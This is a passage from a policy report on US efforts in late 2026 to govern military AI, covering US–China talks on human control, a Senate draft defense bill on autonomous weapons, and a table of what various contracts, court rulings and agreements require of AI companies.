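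The United States was more agreeable in direct talks with China. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. The Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's November report on the talks, no written statement included that agreement. The wording would in any case be easy to satisfy, because an officer who approved a list of targets in ten seconds would be "involved" without necessarily being "in control".

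The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would put the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law. On December 3, Congress was still arguing over the contents of the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Three broader bills, described that month in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, would create a federal regulator for the most advanced AI models, but none had become law.

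| Outcome | What it required of companies in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Hegseth's January strategy | To win a new Pentagon AI contract, accept "any lawful use" |
| OpenAI's agreement | Supply models and engineers; the published limits restrain the Pentagon, and only as far as existing rules do |
| San Francisco ruling for Anthropic | Nothing; it restrains the government |
| Washington ruling against Anthropic | Keep Claude out of work for the Pentagon |
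| Geneva conference | Nothing |
| US and Chinese statements | Nothing |
| Senate's draft defense bill | Nothing unless Congress passes it |

The Senate draft would have the most effect on the weapons themselves. It is addressed to the Pentagon, but it would require a way for operators to intervene and a record of the data behind each choice of target, so the Pentagon would have to order weapons with those features. The features would then become contract terms, which a company's own engineers could help enforce through false-claims suits.
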